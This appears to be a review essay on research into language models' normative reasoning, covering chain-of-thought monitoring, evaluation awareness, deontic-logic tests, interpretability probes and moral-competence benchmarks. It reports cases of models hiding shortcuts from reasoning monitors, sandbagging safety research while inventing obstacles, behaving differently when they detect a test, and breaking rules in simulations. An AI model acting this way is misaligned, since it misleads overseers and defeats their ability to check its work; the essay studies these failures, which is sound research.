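Developers often read the reasoning that models write before they answer, partly to catch them taking shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

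Google's penalty discouraged the model from admitting to a shortcut, much as the nurse's hospital discouraged people from reporting errors by punishing those who did. Someone who read the model's reasoning would have thought it had become more scrupulous than it had, because part of the improvement was only in what it wrote. This can happen without any plan to deceive. Either way, a sincere-sounding account of one's reasons is poor evidence of sincerity if a grader has been scoring the account. Habermas's advice to compare a speaker's words with their actions still works, as long as someone can observe the actions.

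Some models gave unreliable accounts of their reasoning without any such accident. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) measured how often models made up a justification after the fact, and found rates from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for a version of Claude that reasoned at length. Developers have since replaced those models, but the range shows that the severity of the problem varies between models.

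In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra, a more recent OpenAI model, abandoned working solutions on safety research and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created. On otherwise matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when the task was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities work. Its written reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to do worse.

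Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, saw no evidence that this was strategic. He thought it simpler to suppose that the model found the tasks dubious but didn't want to refuse openly. If so, Astra had something like an objection to the rightness of the tasks, but gave a false report about the facts instead of raising it. Similarly, if a nurse thinks a rule is unfair but claims that the reporting form is broken, her colleagues can't answer her real objection, however good it may be.

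### Debates under observation

In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) apply Habermas's categories directly. They ran 100 ten-round debates among four copies of GPT-5.2 on whether AI is conscious. The prompts differed only in their description of who was watching.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo measured vocabulary with the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The dose and the chart" has four different words out of five, a ratio of 0.8. They compared the ratios in the first and last rounds of each debate, and also measured message length.

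| What the models were told | Average rise in ratio | Average message length |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are evaluating you | 24.9% | 1,205 characters |
| You are being evaluated (no institution named) | 24.2% | 1,208 characters |
| An automated AI system is evaluating you | 22.2% | 1,201 characters |
| Nobody is observing you | 20.6% | 1,198 characters |
| University researchers are your audience but aren't evaluating you | 17.7% | 1,239 characters |

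Covas and Hidalgo Toledo call this "functional strategic action", meaning the models adjusted their language to suit the expected audience, whether or not they had any intentions. They add that human evaluators seemed to have a stronger effect than an automated one.

The results give little support to either claim. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only statistically significant difference in vocabulary was between models that researchers were evaluating and models that only had researchers as an audience. Vocabulary didn't differ significantly between evaluated and unobserved models, or between models with human and automated evaluators. The effect on message length was clearer, but the longest messages were only about 3% longer than the shortest.

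The replication results are also hard to explain if the two runs were really independent, as Covas and Hidalgo Toledo report. In three of the four repeated conditions, the average rises matched to the first decimal place, and in the other they differed by half a point. Given how much individual debates varied, averages of 20 debates would usually differ by a point or two.

Even a large and reliable effect on vocabulary would be weak evidence of strategic action, because the ratio depends on layout as well as word choice. Models that researchers were evaluating often wrote numbered lists with headings, and such lists tend to leave out words like "the" and "and", which raises the ratio. Longer texts tend to lower it because they repeat common words, so the longer messages might account for a little of the small rise among models with an audience.

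People who seek agreement also adapt to their listeners. A doctor has to use different words with a colleague and with a frightened patient to communicate well. She acts strategically when she changes her claims or hides her reasons because of what the listener can do for her. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo read all the debates and found that the models took the same positions, at a similar level of sophistication, whoever the judge was. If anything, this is evidence that the models' claims did not depend on the judge.

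A better version of the experiment would tell some models that the evaluators believe AI is conscious and others that the evaluators don't, then check whether the models' conclusions follow the evaluators' opinions when the arguments stay the same. Ideally, the debate would be about something other than AI, since Covas and Hidalgo Toledo acknowledge that debating its own nature may make a model respond unusually to being evaluated.

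### Models that recognise a test

Any of these experiments, like Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's voting test, can mislead if the model infers what the experimenter is looking for. For example, an assistant may stick to an unwelcome answer only because it infers that it is probably being tested for flattery.

Højmark and colleagues told models what users and graders preferred. One model reasoned that it should follow the users because graders would reward that. Another treated the grader's stated preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leaders. Judged by their choices alone, both models would have seemed to ignore the grader, although at least one was strongly influenced by what the grader would reward.

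The problem appears to be growing. Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's Argon recognises evaluations much more often than earlier Gemini models did, though evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results. In one case, Argon rejected a plan to tamper with a compiler because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". It made the right choice, but its reason would no longer apply if the model were confident that nobody would write the paper.

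Højmark and colleagues instilled beliefs through training documents, which avoids stating the grader's preference in the prompt, where a model might recognise it as a test. They also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This result is better evidence of the model's motives than anything the model writes about them, because it shows that the representation affected its behaviour.

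Neither approach is guaranteed to keep working. Højmark and colleagues expect that a sufficiently capable model might detect that someone had altered its beliefs and suppress any behaviour that would expose it.

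## How language models represent obligations and permissions

Someone who asks whether a language model "represents" the claim that a nurse ought to report a dosing error may mean any of four things: whether the model draws the right inferences from the claim; whether it can distinguish the claim from a fact, such as the fact that most nurses approve of reporting; whether something inside the model carries the claim and affects what it writes; or whether the model treats such claims as binding on its own conduct. A model could draw the right inferences without treating any claim as binding, so a model that shapes its conduct to suit its grader may still understand what people ought to do.

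### The logic of obligation

Deontic logic, the formal theory of obligation and permission, writes OA for "A is obligatory", PA for "A is permitted" and ¬ for "not". An act is permitted exactly when there is no obligation to refrain from it, so PA means the same as ¬O¬A. In the standard version, OA is true if A happens in every situation where everyone does what they should, and PA is true if A happens in at least one of those situations. If at least one such situation exists, OA implies PA, so a nurse who must report an error is also permitted to report it.

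The step from obligation to permission matters because it forces a speaker to deal with conflicting rules. Suppose one hospital rule requires the nurse to report and a confidentiality rule forbids it. Under the first rule, she is obligated to report (OA), so she is permitted to report (PA) and has no obligation to refrain. Under the confidentiality rule, she does have an obligation to refrain. Anyone who accepts the step has to conclude that at least one of the rules doesn't bind her in this case.

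Standard deontic logic handles "or" badly. If someone has to post a letter, the logic implies that they have to either post it or burn it, a result known as Ross's paradox. The logic also doesn't allow the inference from "you may have an apple or a banana" to "you may have an apple", which almost everyone would make. Researchers testing language models on these inferences therefore have to choose between grading by the logic and grading by common sense.

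### Five models on obligation and permission

In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 640 problems with one premise and 480 syllogisms with two. The models had to judge whether a conclusion about obligation or permission followed. Some problems agreed with common sense, some contradicted it ("It is not obligatory to care for your children"), and some used nonsense verbs such as "flibbertigibbet". The researchers graded the disputed inferences with "or" by common sense. They also wrote problems of similar form about what is certain or possible, to see whether any difficulty was specific to norms.

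These are the percentages of correct answers on the one-premise problems, with and without a worked example of each pattern in the prompt:

| Model | Obligation, no examples | Obligation, with examples | Certainty, no examples | Certainty, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 92.3 |
| Phi-4 | 82.5 | 80.9 | 92.1 | 84.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.4 | 87.2 | 84.8 | 85.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.8 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
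| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 86.8 |

When given no examples, every model did worse on obligation than on certainty. Much of GPT-4o's gap comes from the three "or" patterns, which the certainty problems don't include. On the eight patterns that both sets share, it scored 90.6% on obligation and 93.8% on certainty. It did better with obligation on syllogisms, scoring 78.3% compared with 62.9% for certainty. These results therefore don't show a general weakness with "ought".

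GPT-4o accepted the inference from "obligatory" to "permitted" only 57% of the time without examples, but it always accepted the logically equivalent inference from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". The other four models showed the same inconsistency to varying degrees.

Ozeki and colleagues think the wording of the permission often causes these errors. GPT-4o denied that "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health", because "can choose" suggested that the person was free not to. Many people would agree, since "you may" in ordinary English usually suggests that you may also refrain, while "you may not" forbids. Someone who follows ordinary usage will therefore reject the inference from "must" to "may" but accept the logically equivalent inference from "may not" to "don't have to", as GPT-4o did. An assistant that read a hospital policy this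 way could tell a nurse that a mandatory report was optional.

The errors with negation are harder to excuse. The models did worst on syllogisms like this one: if Mia is a first-year student, she must submit assignments; Mia is not a first-year student; so she isn't required to submit them. The conclusion doesn't follow, because another rule may require it. The nurse would make the same mistake if she argued that whoever gave the dose must report it, so she has no duty to report it because she didn't give it. She would be right only if the rule required that person alone to report. An assistant that missed this mistake could accept her objection even if it had no tendency to please users.

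Reasoning step by step didn't reliably help. "Not permitted to do it" means the same as "obligatory not to do it", but GPT-4o's accuracy at inferring the second from the first fell from 72% to 32% when it reasoned step by step.

All five models are now old, and tests of newer ones have used different tasks. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a puzzle in which a model picks the cards that could reveal a broken rule. If the rule obliges a guard to unlock the door when it is sunny, the right cards are "sunny" and "guard leaving". Two Qwen3 models and the larger of two gpt-oss models chose those cards, while three sizes of Gemma 3 did not. The paper presents this puzzle as an example of an error, so the results don't show how often each model fails.

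*DeonticBench* (2026) tests how well models apply formal statutes and policies to cases. All 11 models tested, including five built for reasoning, struggled on the hard problems, and more reasoning effort didn't consistently help. Applying a statute also requires finding the relevant clauses and fitting the facts to them, so these scores are weak evidence of how well models handle the logic of "must" itself. The strongest current models probably no longer fail at one-step inferences, but keeping track of which rules apply in a long document may well be harder.

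### "Is wrong" and "is thought wrong"

A model might draw every inference correctly while only reacting to the word "must". Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, added words such as "must" and "should" to everyday sentences that stated no real obligation. GPT-4o classified 2% of the sentences as obligations before the change and 98% after. The words also influenced people, but less. On a scale from 0 to 5, they raised people's average rating of such sentences from 1.9 to 3.3, and GPT-4o's from 0.1 to 4.9. When sentences from a collection about duties lacked the keyword, GPT-4o gave them an average of 0.3, while people gave them 3.1.

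The main prompt asked whether a sentence "is deontic", and "You must carry an umbrella" arguably is, whether or not anyone has such a duty. But the effect persisted when Park and colleagues asked directly whether the sentence was an obligation. Giving the models examples with explanations reduced the effect, so at least part of the problem lay in how the models interpreted the task.

*The Deontic Gap* (2026) compared 11 models from seven organisations with human writers who answered the same requests for advice and moral judgement, and found that every model used the language of obligation less than the human writers did. A hospital assistant that follows this pattern will tell a nurse that she "might consider" reporting, which is polite but gives her less of a claim to dispute.

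Distinguishing a normative claim from a report of what people approve of is harder than recognising the word "must". The two differ in meaning, since someone can say without contradiction that everyone on the ward approves of silence and that silence is wrong. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that training can't teach this difference reliably, because the training data record only what people chose, preferred or corrected. The argument relies on David Hume's observation that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what ought to be.

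Hume's point is about logical deduction, though, and learning a concept doesn't require deducing it. Children also learn the word "wrong" from what other people say and do, and later use it to criticize the people who taught them. The argument shows that the data don't guarantee that a model will acquire the right concept, but it could still do so.

Some researchers define norms in a way that removes the distinction. *Reading the Room* (2026) treats a group's norms as patterns of behaviour that its members enforce by punishing violations, including "silly rules" that benefit nobody. A model that learned norms this way could adapt to almost any community. On the nurse's ward, it would learn that people punish those who report, but it would need some other ability to question whether that punishment is right.

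*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) comes closer to a useful test by using three questions about the same case: "Is it right to report?", "Do people report?" and what the model itself would do. Comparing the answers separates what is right from what is common. But the paper describes its question about rightness as one about socially approved behaviour, which merges rightness with approval again. Adding "Do people think it is right to report?" would separate the two.

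The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes how psychologists test whether children distinguish moral rules from conventions. Elliot Turiel asked children whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it, and whether it would be wrong in other places and at other times. By the age of four, most children say that hitting would still be wrong, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the school permitted it. Critics reply that people in non-Western cultures treat many more acts as moral than Turiel's definition allows.

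The question about authority would be a suitable test for the hospital's assistant regardless of who is right. If the assistant says that hiding a dosing error would be acceptable if the hospital allowed it, it is treating the duty not to hide errors as a mere convention, and it can't support the nurse when she argues that the hospital's rule is unjustified. A tester would need new cases, since a model was probably trained on many descriptions of the ones used with children, such as hitting and pyjamas.

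A language model's behaviour alone can mislead us about how it represents rules. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade even unjust, absurd and illegitimate rules. A model that refuses may have mistaken a rule in force for a justified one, or it may have recognised that the rule was unjustified and refused anyway.

### Probing and intervention

Researchers can also study a model's internal activations. Each layer represents every word or part of a word as a list of numbers, often thousands, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and uses the total to predict a label, such as "moral" or "not moral". The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. If the probe predicts labels accurately on new text, the activations contain information about the label.

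But the model might not use that information, even if a researcher can read it from the activations. To find out whether something affects the output, a researcher has to change it. In steering, she adds a multiple of the direction to the activations, replacing h with h + αv, where h is the list of activations, v the direction and α the strength. She can also remove the direction, or copy a component's output on one prompt into the model's run on another.

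A large enough change to a model's activations in almost any direction will alter its answers, so tests of a particular direction need controls. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) counts a direction as causally relevant only if its effect clearly exceeds those of 100 random directions of equal length and 10 directions built from irrelevant words.

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) show how much the controls matter. They gave 14 open models pairs of phrases that differed by a word or so, such as "comforting a crying child" and "mocking a crying child", and measured how strongly each model favoured words like "good" or "right" to complete the better phrase. They then identified the ten attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier words) in each model that seemed to matter most for moral judgements.

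These heads had as large a share of the effect when the pairs differed in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence as when they differed morally, so they were not specifically moral. With the word "morally" in the prompt, the ratio of the moral share to the non-moral share was 1.00 (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07). Removing the ten heads reduced the preference for the better phrase by a fifth to a quarter, whereas removing ten random heads reduced it by about 1%. On 400 sentences from an existing ethics benchmark, removing the ten heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37% to 39%.

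The same study shows why probing isn't enough to establish which heads affect the verdict. A classifier using the output of the ten heads identified which of the five standards a phrase involved with 83% accuracy. It was just as accurate using the output of ten random heads, which had almost no effect on the verdict.

Liga and colleagues also examined features, the simpler patterns into which another program breaks down the activations. Many features that seemed to represent moral concepts mostly detected the word "morally". They responded almost as strongly to "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally", which judges nobody's conduct, and barely responded to moral phrases that lacked the word. A researcher who compared moral prompts only with neutral ones could easily have mistaken such a feature for a moral concept.

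The models could usually tell moral matters from matters of prudence. When they completed "is a matter of", the standard they preferred agreed with human annotators 81% to 92% of the time. This distinction had some influence on their verdicts. In seven of the eight models tested, removing the direction associated with moral words weakened moral judgements by 2% to 11% and other judgements less or not at all. So the models mostly used the same mechanisms for both kinds of judgement. Psychologists disagree about whether people do the same, so it is too early to count this against the models.

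*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained probes for six kinds of moral concern and found directions that overlapped but remained distinct. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) built directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity by subtracting average activations for one type of scenario from those for another, using breaches of non-moral social norms as a control. Steering along these directions shifted the models' moral answers in predictable ways.

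Yu and colleagues also found that this structure emerges when models learn to predict text, and that later training changes only parts of it. This makes it less plausible that reward training leaves a model with only a score in place of moral concepts, since the concepts formed before any scoring. A model might still learn to use them only to get high scores.

*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) asked language models whether an act was acceptable, sometimes citing a social rule and sometimes asking about outcomes. In three models, one direction tracked the kind of question, and another, almost independent direction tracked whether the act was acceptable. Steering along the first direction shifted one model's verdicts by 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.8 and 0.6 for two random directions.

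The probe for question type scored 100% on the benchmark's own phrasing but only 59% on 32 newly written items. It got 19 right, while guessing would get about 16 and a simple keyword search got 24. Shi sensibly describes the result as sensitivity to how someone poses a moral question rather than internalised normative reasoning.

The interventions provide little evidence about obligation as such, because Liga and colleagues scored words like "good" and "wrong", and Shi asked what was acceptable. Giving a kidney to a stranger is good and acceptable, but hardly anyone would call it obligatory. A better experiment would test whether a model has an internal state that distinguishes what the nurse must do from what would be admirable, and whether changing that state changes the model's advice.

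### Encoding a norm and being governed by it

Sarma's objection that a model can encode a norm without being governed by it still applies to all these findings. They show that internal states affect how a model judges other people's conduct, but they don't show what the model itself does when breaking a norm would help it finish a task or please a grader.

Models' verdicts don't always match their actions. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* reports that GPT-5 consistently condemned harmless but taboo acts, yet often helped when users asked. It always refused when the user had openly malicious intentions. The mismatch could mean that GPT-5's condemnation doesn't determine what it does, although people also help with things they disapprove of when they think the choice is someone else's.

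*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, 2026) found that some of 13 models gave moral justifications that didn't fit the action they chose. Relatedly, *NORA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that models often proposed plausible actions for scenes on video but had trouble connecting them to the right facts and reasons. The late version of o3 that described its own plan as a broken promise, and then carried it out, is a clearer case than these, because it had evidently registered the norm and the norm applied to the model itself.

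To answer Sarma, an experimenter would have to show that a state representing the norm controls what the model does when it has an incentive to violate it. Suppose the hospital rates its assistant by how few errors the ward reports, and the nurse asks whether the patient received the right dose. The experimenter first finds a state that is active when the assistant is about to deceive someone, and checks that it is also active when the deception is worded in unfamiliar ways. She then suppresses that state in some runs and the assistant's representation of whoever rates it in others.

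| Experimenter's change | If the norm governs the assistant | If its rating governs the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | It tells the nurse about the error | It hides the error |
| Suppress the state that registers deception | It starts to hide the error | It still hides the error |
| Suppress the representation of the rater | It still tells the nurse | It loses its reason to hide the error |

She would also have to check that the assistant could still read the chart correctly after each change, since it can't be withholding a dose it can no longer read. The pattern in the middle column would be good evidence that the norm affects the assistant's behavior. Sarma might still ask whether a larger reward would overcome the norm, and the experimenter could only respond by testing larger rewards.

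A follower of Habermas would also want to vary the nurse's arguments. If she shows that a norm is unjustified, the state that represents it should influence the assistant's behaviour less, but not if she merely insists. Part of this experiment is already feasible, because Anthropic has suppressed the representation of a grader in Claude Fable 5 and observed the effect. Finding a state that represents the breach of a norm is harder, because a candidate may turn out to detect only a word, as the supposed moral features did.

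## Tests of moral competence

Few researchers can suppress a model's internal states one at a time, so most judge a model by what it writes. They have mainly tested moral performance, which means producing morally acceptable outputs, regardless of how the model arrives at them. An assistant that tells a nurse to report a dosing error performs well even if it does so only because the words "dosing error" usually come before advice to report. It would give the same advice about a dosing error made on a plastic dummy in a training exercise. Moral competence means producing acceptable outputs on the basis of the considerations that make them acceptable, so a test of it has to detect when an assistant is relying on word associations instead.

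### Why acceptable answers are weak evidence

In 2026, Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing moral competence. One of them, the philosopher Joshua May, told the university news site UAB Reporter (2026) that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning even to that of the New York Times' ethics column. May thinks this proves little, because one can "perform well but not understand".

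The roadmap calls the danger of imitation the facsimile problem. Models' training data includes most published moral test questions and experts' commentary on them, so a good answer may be a copy. Testers therefore need new questions, designed so that a model can't just guess the expected answer. They also need to test how moral considerations interact. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A tester can vary details of both kinds and check that only the relevant ones change the answer. Some models even gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or asked for a brief reply.

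Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that a model may also answer from incompatible moral perspectives and have no stable one of its own. UAB Reporter describes the difficulty as moral variation between cultures and areas of life. A single answer key will mark some good answers wrong if cultures reasonably differ, and a model that adopts whatever standpoint the wording suggests can match almost any key without holding a view.

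May doesn't believe that any current system is morally competent. Freire and colleagues add that the term "moral competence" may not fit language models at all, since accounts of human moral judgment usually include feeling and concern for others. But a tester can set that question aside and check whether the right considerations shape a model's output.

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that evaluated the ethics of language models between 2020 and mid-2025. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference, such as the judgments of paid participants. Only 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, and three tested whether a model could detect that it needed more information. None checked whether a model's justification was the real basis of its verdict.

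Snoswell and colleagues also doubt that most moral questions have a reference answer. Reasonable people disagree, and adding up their judgments can produce a standard that contradicts itself. Suppose three nurses agree that their colleague must report if there was an error and the rule covers her, and otherwise not:

| | There was an error | The rule covers her | She must report |
|---|---|---|---|
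| First nurse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second nurse | Yes | No | No |
| Third nurse | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each nurse's own answers are consistent. A model that accepted the majority's first two answers and reasoned correctly from them would be marked wrong on the last. Snoswell and colleagues would rather test whether a model's verdicts fall within a reasonable range, whether it can justify them, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are ones a reasonable person might make.

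### Five skills, and facts buried in detail

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) divides moral competence into five skills: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why they matter, combining these reasons into a judgment, and noticing what further information would help.

In the first experiment, six models and 22 members of the public answered questions about 12 published cases. The researchers picked the best human answer to each case, and 590 other people compared pairs of answers on each skill. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any skill, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four.

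The second experiment used 12 new cases that avoided morally loaded words and mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones. The same six models took part, along with newly recruited members of the public and some professional philosophers.

Kilov and colleagues analysed the comparisons with the same formula that reward models use, so their results convert into the probability that a rater prefers the model's answer to the public's. These are the probabilities for identifying relevant features:

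| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal. The change is consistent but not huge, since raters still preferred the worst model's answers about four times in ten. The models were the same in both experiments, so they can't explain it. The cases probably do, but different people also wrote the human answers the second time, and most of the raters lived in Britain, whereas most of the first group lived in North America.

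Some skills held up better on the new cases. No model differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or reaching a clear conclusion, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was better at noticing missing information. An assistant with that skill might ask the nurse whether anyone had changed the order since the morning.

The philosophers did no better than the public on any skill. Ordinary people may reason about everyday dilemmas as well as philosophers do. Or the raters, who weren't experts, may have been unable to recognise better moral reasoning, in which case their preference for the models in the first experiment is weak evidence that the models reasoned better.

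### The same dilemmas with a different task

MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark, contains 1,000 moral dilemmas with scoring criteria written by people trained in philosophy. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) contrasts the benchmark, which is meant to evaluate reasoning, with older ones that often focus on outcomes. A model writes an analysis of each dilemma, and an automated judge checks whether it meets each criterion. Even the best models scored lower than one might expect.

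Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think that the comparison was unfair. The human experts had listed everything a good analysis might consider, while the models had to write one analysis, which has no need to mention everything. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write lists of criteria too, and measured how much of the human lists these covered in 100 cases:

| Model | Score for its analysis | Score for its list |
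|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

The models and cases are the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the task. The scoring criteria also lowered the original results. Zhu and Lazar report that 44% of the human criteria broke MoReBench's requirement that criteria be general, and that rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

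This is good evidence that the original scores understated what models know. It is less clear that the lists measure moral reasoning. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are small, old models, yet their lists covered more than those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more capable model. Coverage therefore probably reflects familiarity with the things people usually mention in moral discussions. Zhu and Lazar distinguish having this knowledge from organising it into a sound answer.

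They also counted considerations that appeared on only one side. Across 11 models and 100 cases, they found 5,748 that only models had listed and 2,542 that only humans had. GPT-5.4 helped decide which considerations were unique, and its own lists had the highest ratio, with 4.4 model-only considerations for every human-only one, compared with 1.6 to 2.9 for the other models. GPT-5.4's lists may really be broader, but the count needs to be repeated with another judge. A longer list also isn't always better. A nurse with a patient to attend to needs the two considerations that decide the matter, and a list of thirty would slow the nurse down.

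Zhu and Lazar are much more optimistic than Kilov and colleagues, although Lazar worked on both papers. The two papers tested different models, but newer models can't be the main explanation for the difference, because the small, old models also wrote good lists of criteria. The cases and the task matter more. Asking a model for criteria for analysing a dilemma reveals that the problem is moral, while Kilov and colleagues hid the moral facts among others. Both results can be true if models can state what tends to matter but don't always identify it in a cluttered description. Current models may have overcome this, and rerunning the cluttered cases would show whether they have.

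### Values and norms

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that most evaluations measure values and neglect norms. They distinguish two problems, and a model could solve either without solving the other. The "moral value problem" is to predict how a population would judge a case. If 70% of nurses would report an error and 30% would keep quiet, a model solves this problem by predicting that split. The "moral norm problem" is to validly derive a judgment from a moral theory's principles and the relevant facts.

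Their main example is Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people care about, such as harm and fairness. Someone who cares about harm may be a utilitarian, who adds up everyone's harms, or a Kantian, who refuses to use one person merely as a means no matter how much harm that would prevent. These two can disagree completely about what to do, so a questionnaire showing that a model cares about harm doesn't show which principle it can apply. Kierans and colleagues say the LLM Ethics Benchmark, a 2025 test, has this flaw. Its designers define moral reasoning as applying principles but score models by their moral foundations.

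The survey by Snoswell and colleagues partly supports the charge. Three-quarters of the papers it reviewed compared verdicts with a reference standard, often other people's judgments. But only nine of the 69 papers used Moral Foundations Theory, so that confusion can't explain most of the field's problems.

Kierans and colleagues also criticise MoReBench because a model can meet its criteria with a short answer that reveals little reasoning, or by mentioning a consideration without using it. The second criticism applies even more strongly to Zhu and Lazar's lists, which contain only mentions of considerations.

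As a remedy, Kierans and colleagues want experts to build shared datasets that connect moral theories to their principles and show how to apply them. These would help test whether a model can apply a norm it has been given, but not whether it can defend that norm. For example, if the assistant correctly derives "report the error" from utilitarian premises, it still hasn't defended those premises to a nurse who rejects utilitarianism.

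### Coherence without an answer key

People who disagree about the right answer can still agree that rewording the question shouldn't change the answer. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) used this idea in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* to build a test that needs no answer key or human baseline. They put nine models in charge of simulated tasks that each required a choice between two defensible actions, and ran every version of a task many times to measure how often a model chose each action.

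They scored four conditions:

- **Stability.** The rate should stay the same when only the wording changes.
- **Monotonicity.** As the stakes rise, the rate may rise, fall or stay level, but it shouldn't go back and forth. If it goes 20%, 40%, 30%, 60%, 80%, it moves 80 points in total but ends only 60 from where it started, which gives 60/80 = 0.75 before a correction for chance.
- **Decisiveness.** For a rate p, the score is 1 − 4p(1 − p), averaged over the levels of stakes. A model that always makes the same choice scores 1, one that does so 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that splits evenly scores 0.
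- **Pareto viability.** When everyone affected prefers one option and every authority permits it, the model should choose that option. If it does so in a share c of runs, it scores 2c − 1.

The overall score is the fourth root of the product, so a zero on any condition makes the whole score zero.

In one task, a model monitors a chemical plant with a growing leak and has instructions to wait for legal review. In another, it can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a prospective customer of a financial service asks what data the company collects, and the model can answer directly or send a link to the privacy policy. Each model went through 10,500 runs.

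No model met all the conditions in all three tasks, and average scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.75. Most models responded sensibly to rising stakes. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the expensive plan 96% of the time when it cost a little more and 2% of the time when it cost half the customer's pension. The models handled changes in wording much worse. For eight of the nine, paraphrases of at least one task changed the rate by more than 50 percentage points at the same stakes, and by 99 points in the worst case.

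Low decisiveness is easier to excuse, because someone with two defensible options may reasonably choose either. But a hospital could hardly use an assistant that told half its nurses to report an error and the other half not to.

A high score doesn't establish competence either. A simple program that always obeyed the engineer unless a manager overruled the request could do very well in the chemical plant test, where Llama 3.3 scored 1.00. Libert and colleagues accept this and present their conditions as minimum requirements. They also warn that a score applies to a model with particular settings. In an earlier simulation about insider trading, DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5% of runs when the randomness of its output was turned off and in 53% when it was set to a moderate level.

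Claude's behaviour in the data task is particularly relevant to communicative action. It nearly always answered the customer directly, which made it perfectly decisive. But in some runs it did so even after it had lost its reason to, because the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had said that the online policy would be preferable. GPT-5.4 was unstable and indecisive in the same task, but it chose correctly whenever the facts settled which choice was right.

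### Whether a justification survives questioning

The test in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) comes closest to Habermas's demand that speakers defend their claims in argument. It allows a model to reach any verdict, then presents the model with the objections to which its own argument is open.

The method relies on the work of Douglas Walton, a philosopher who catalogued common patterns of argument. Each pattern comes with critical questions. Someone who appeals to an expert, for instance, should be able to say whether the expert knows the relevant field. The procedure has four steps:

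1. A model responds to a moral dilemma. The researchers collect both the reasoning it wrote before its verdict and the justification it gave afterwards.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the main pattern of argument in each text and adapts that pattern's critical questions to the case.
3. The original model answers the questions.
4. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score each answer and the defence as a whole. They assess whether the claims are acceptable, whether they are relevant, and whether they give sufficient grounds for the conclusion.

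Suppose the hospital's assistant argues that the nurse should report the error because reporting protects patients. Evaluators might ask whether something else would protect them better, and whether reporting would damage anything else the ward values. The assistant could score well by relying on either duties or consequences, as long as its answers supported its conclusion.

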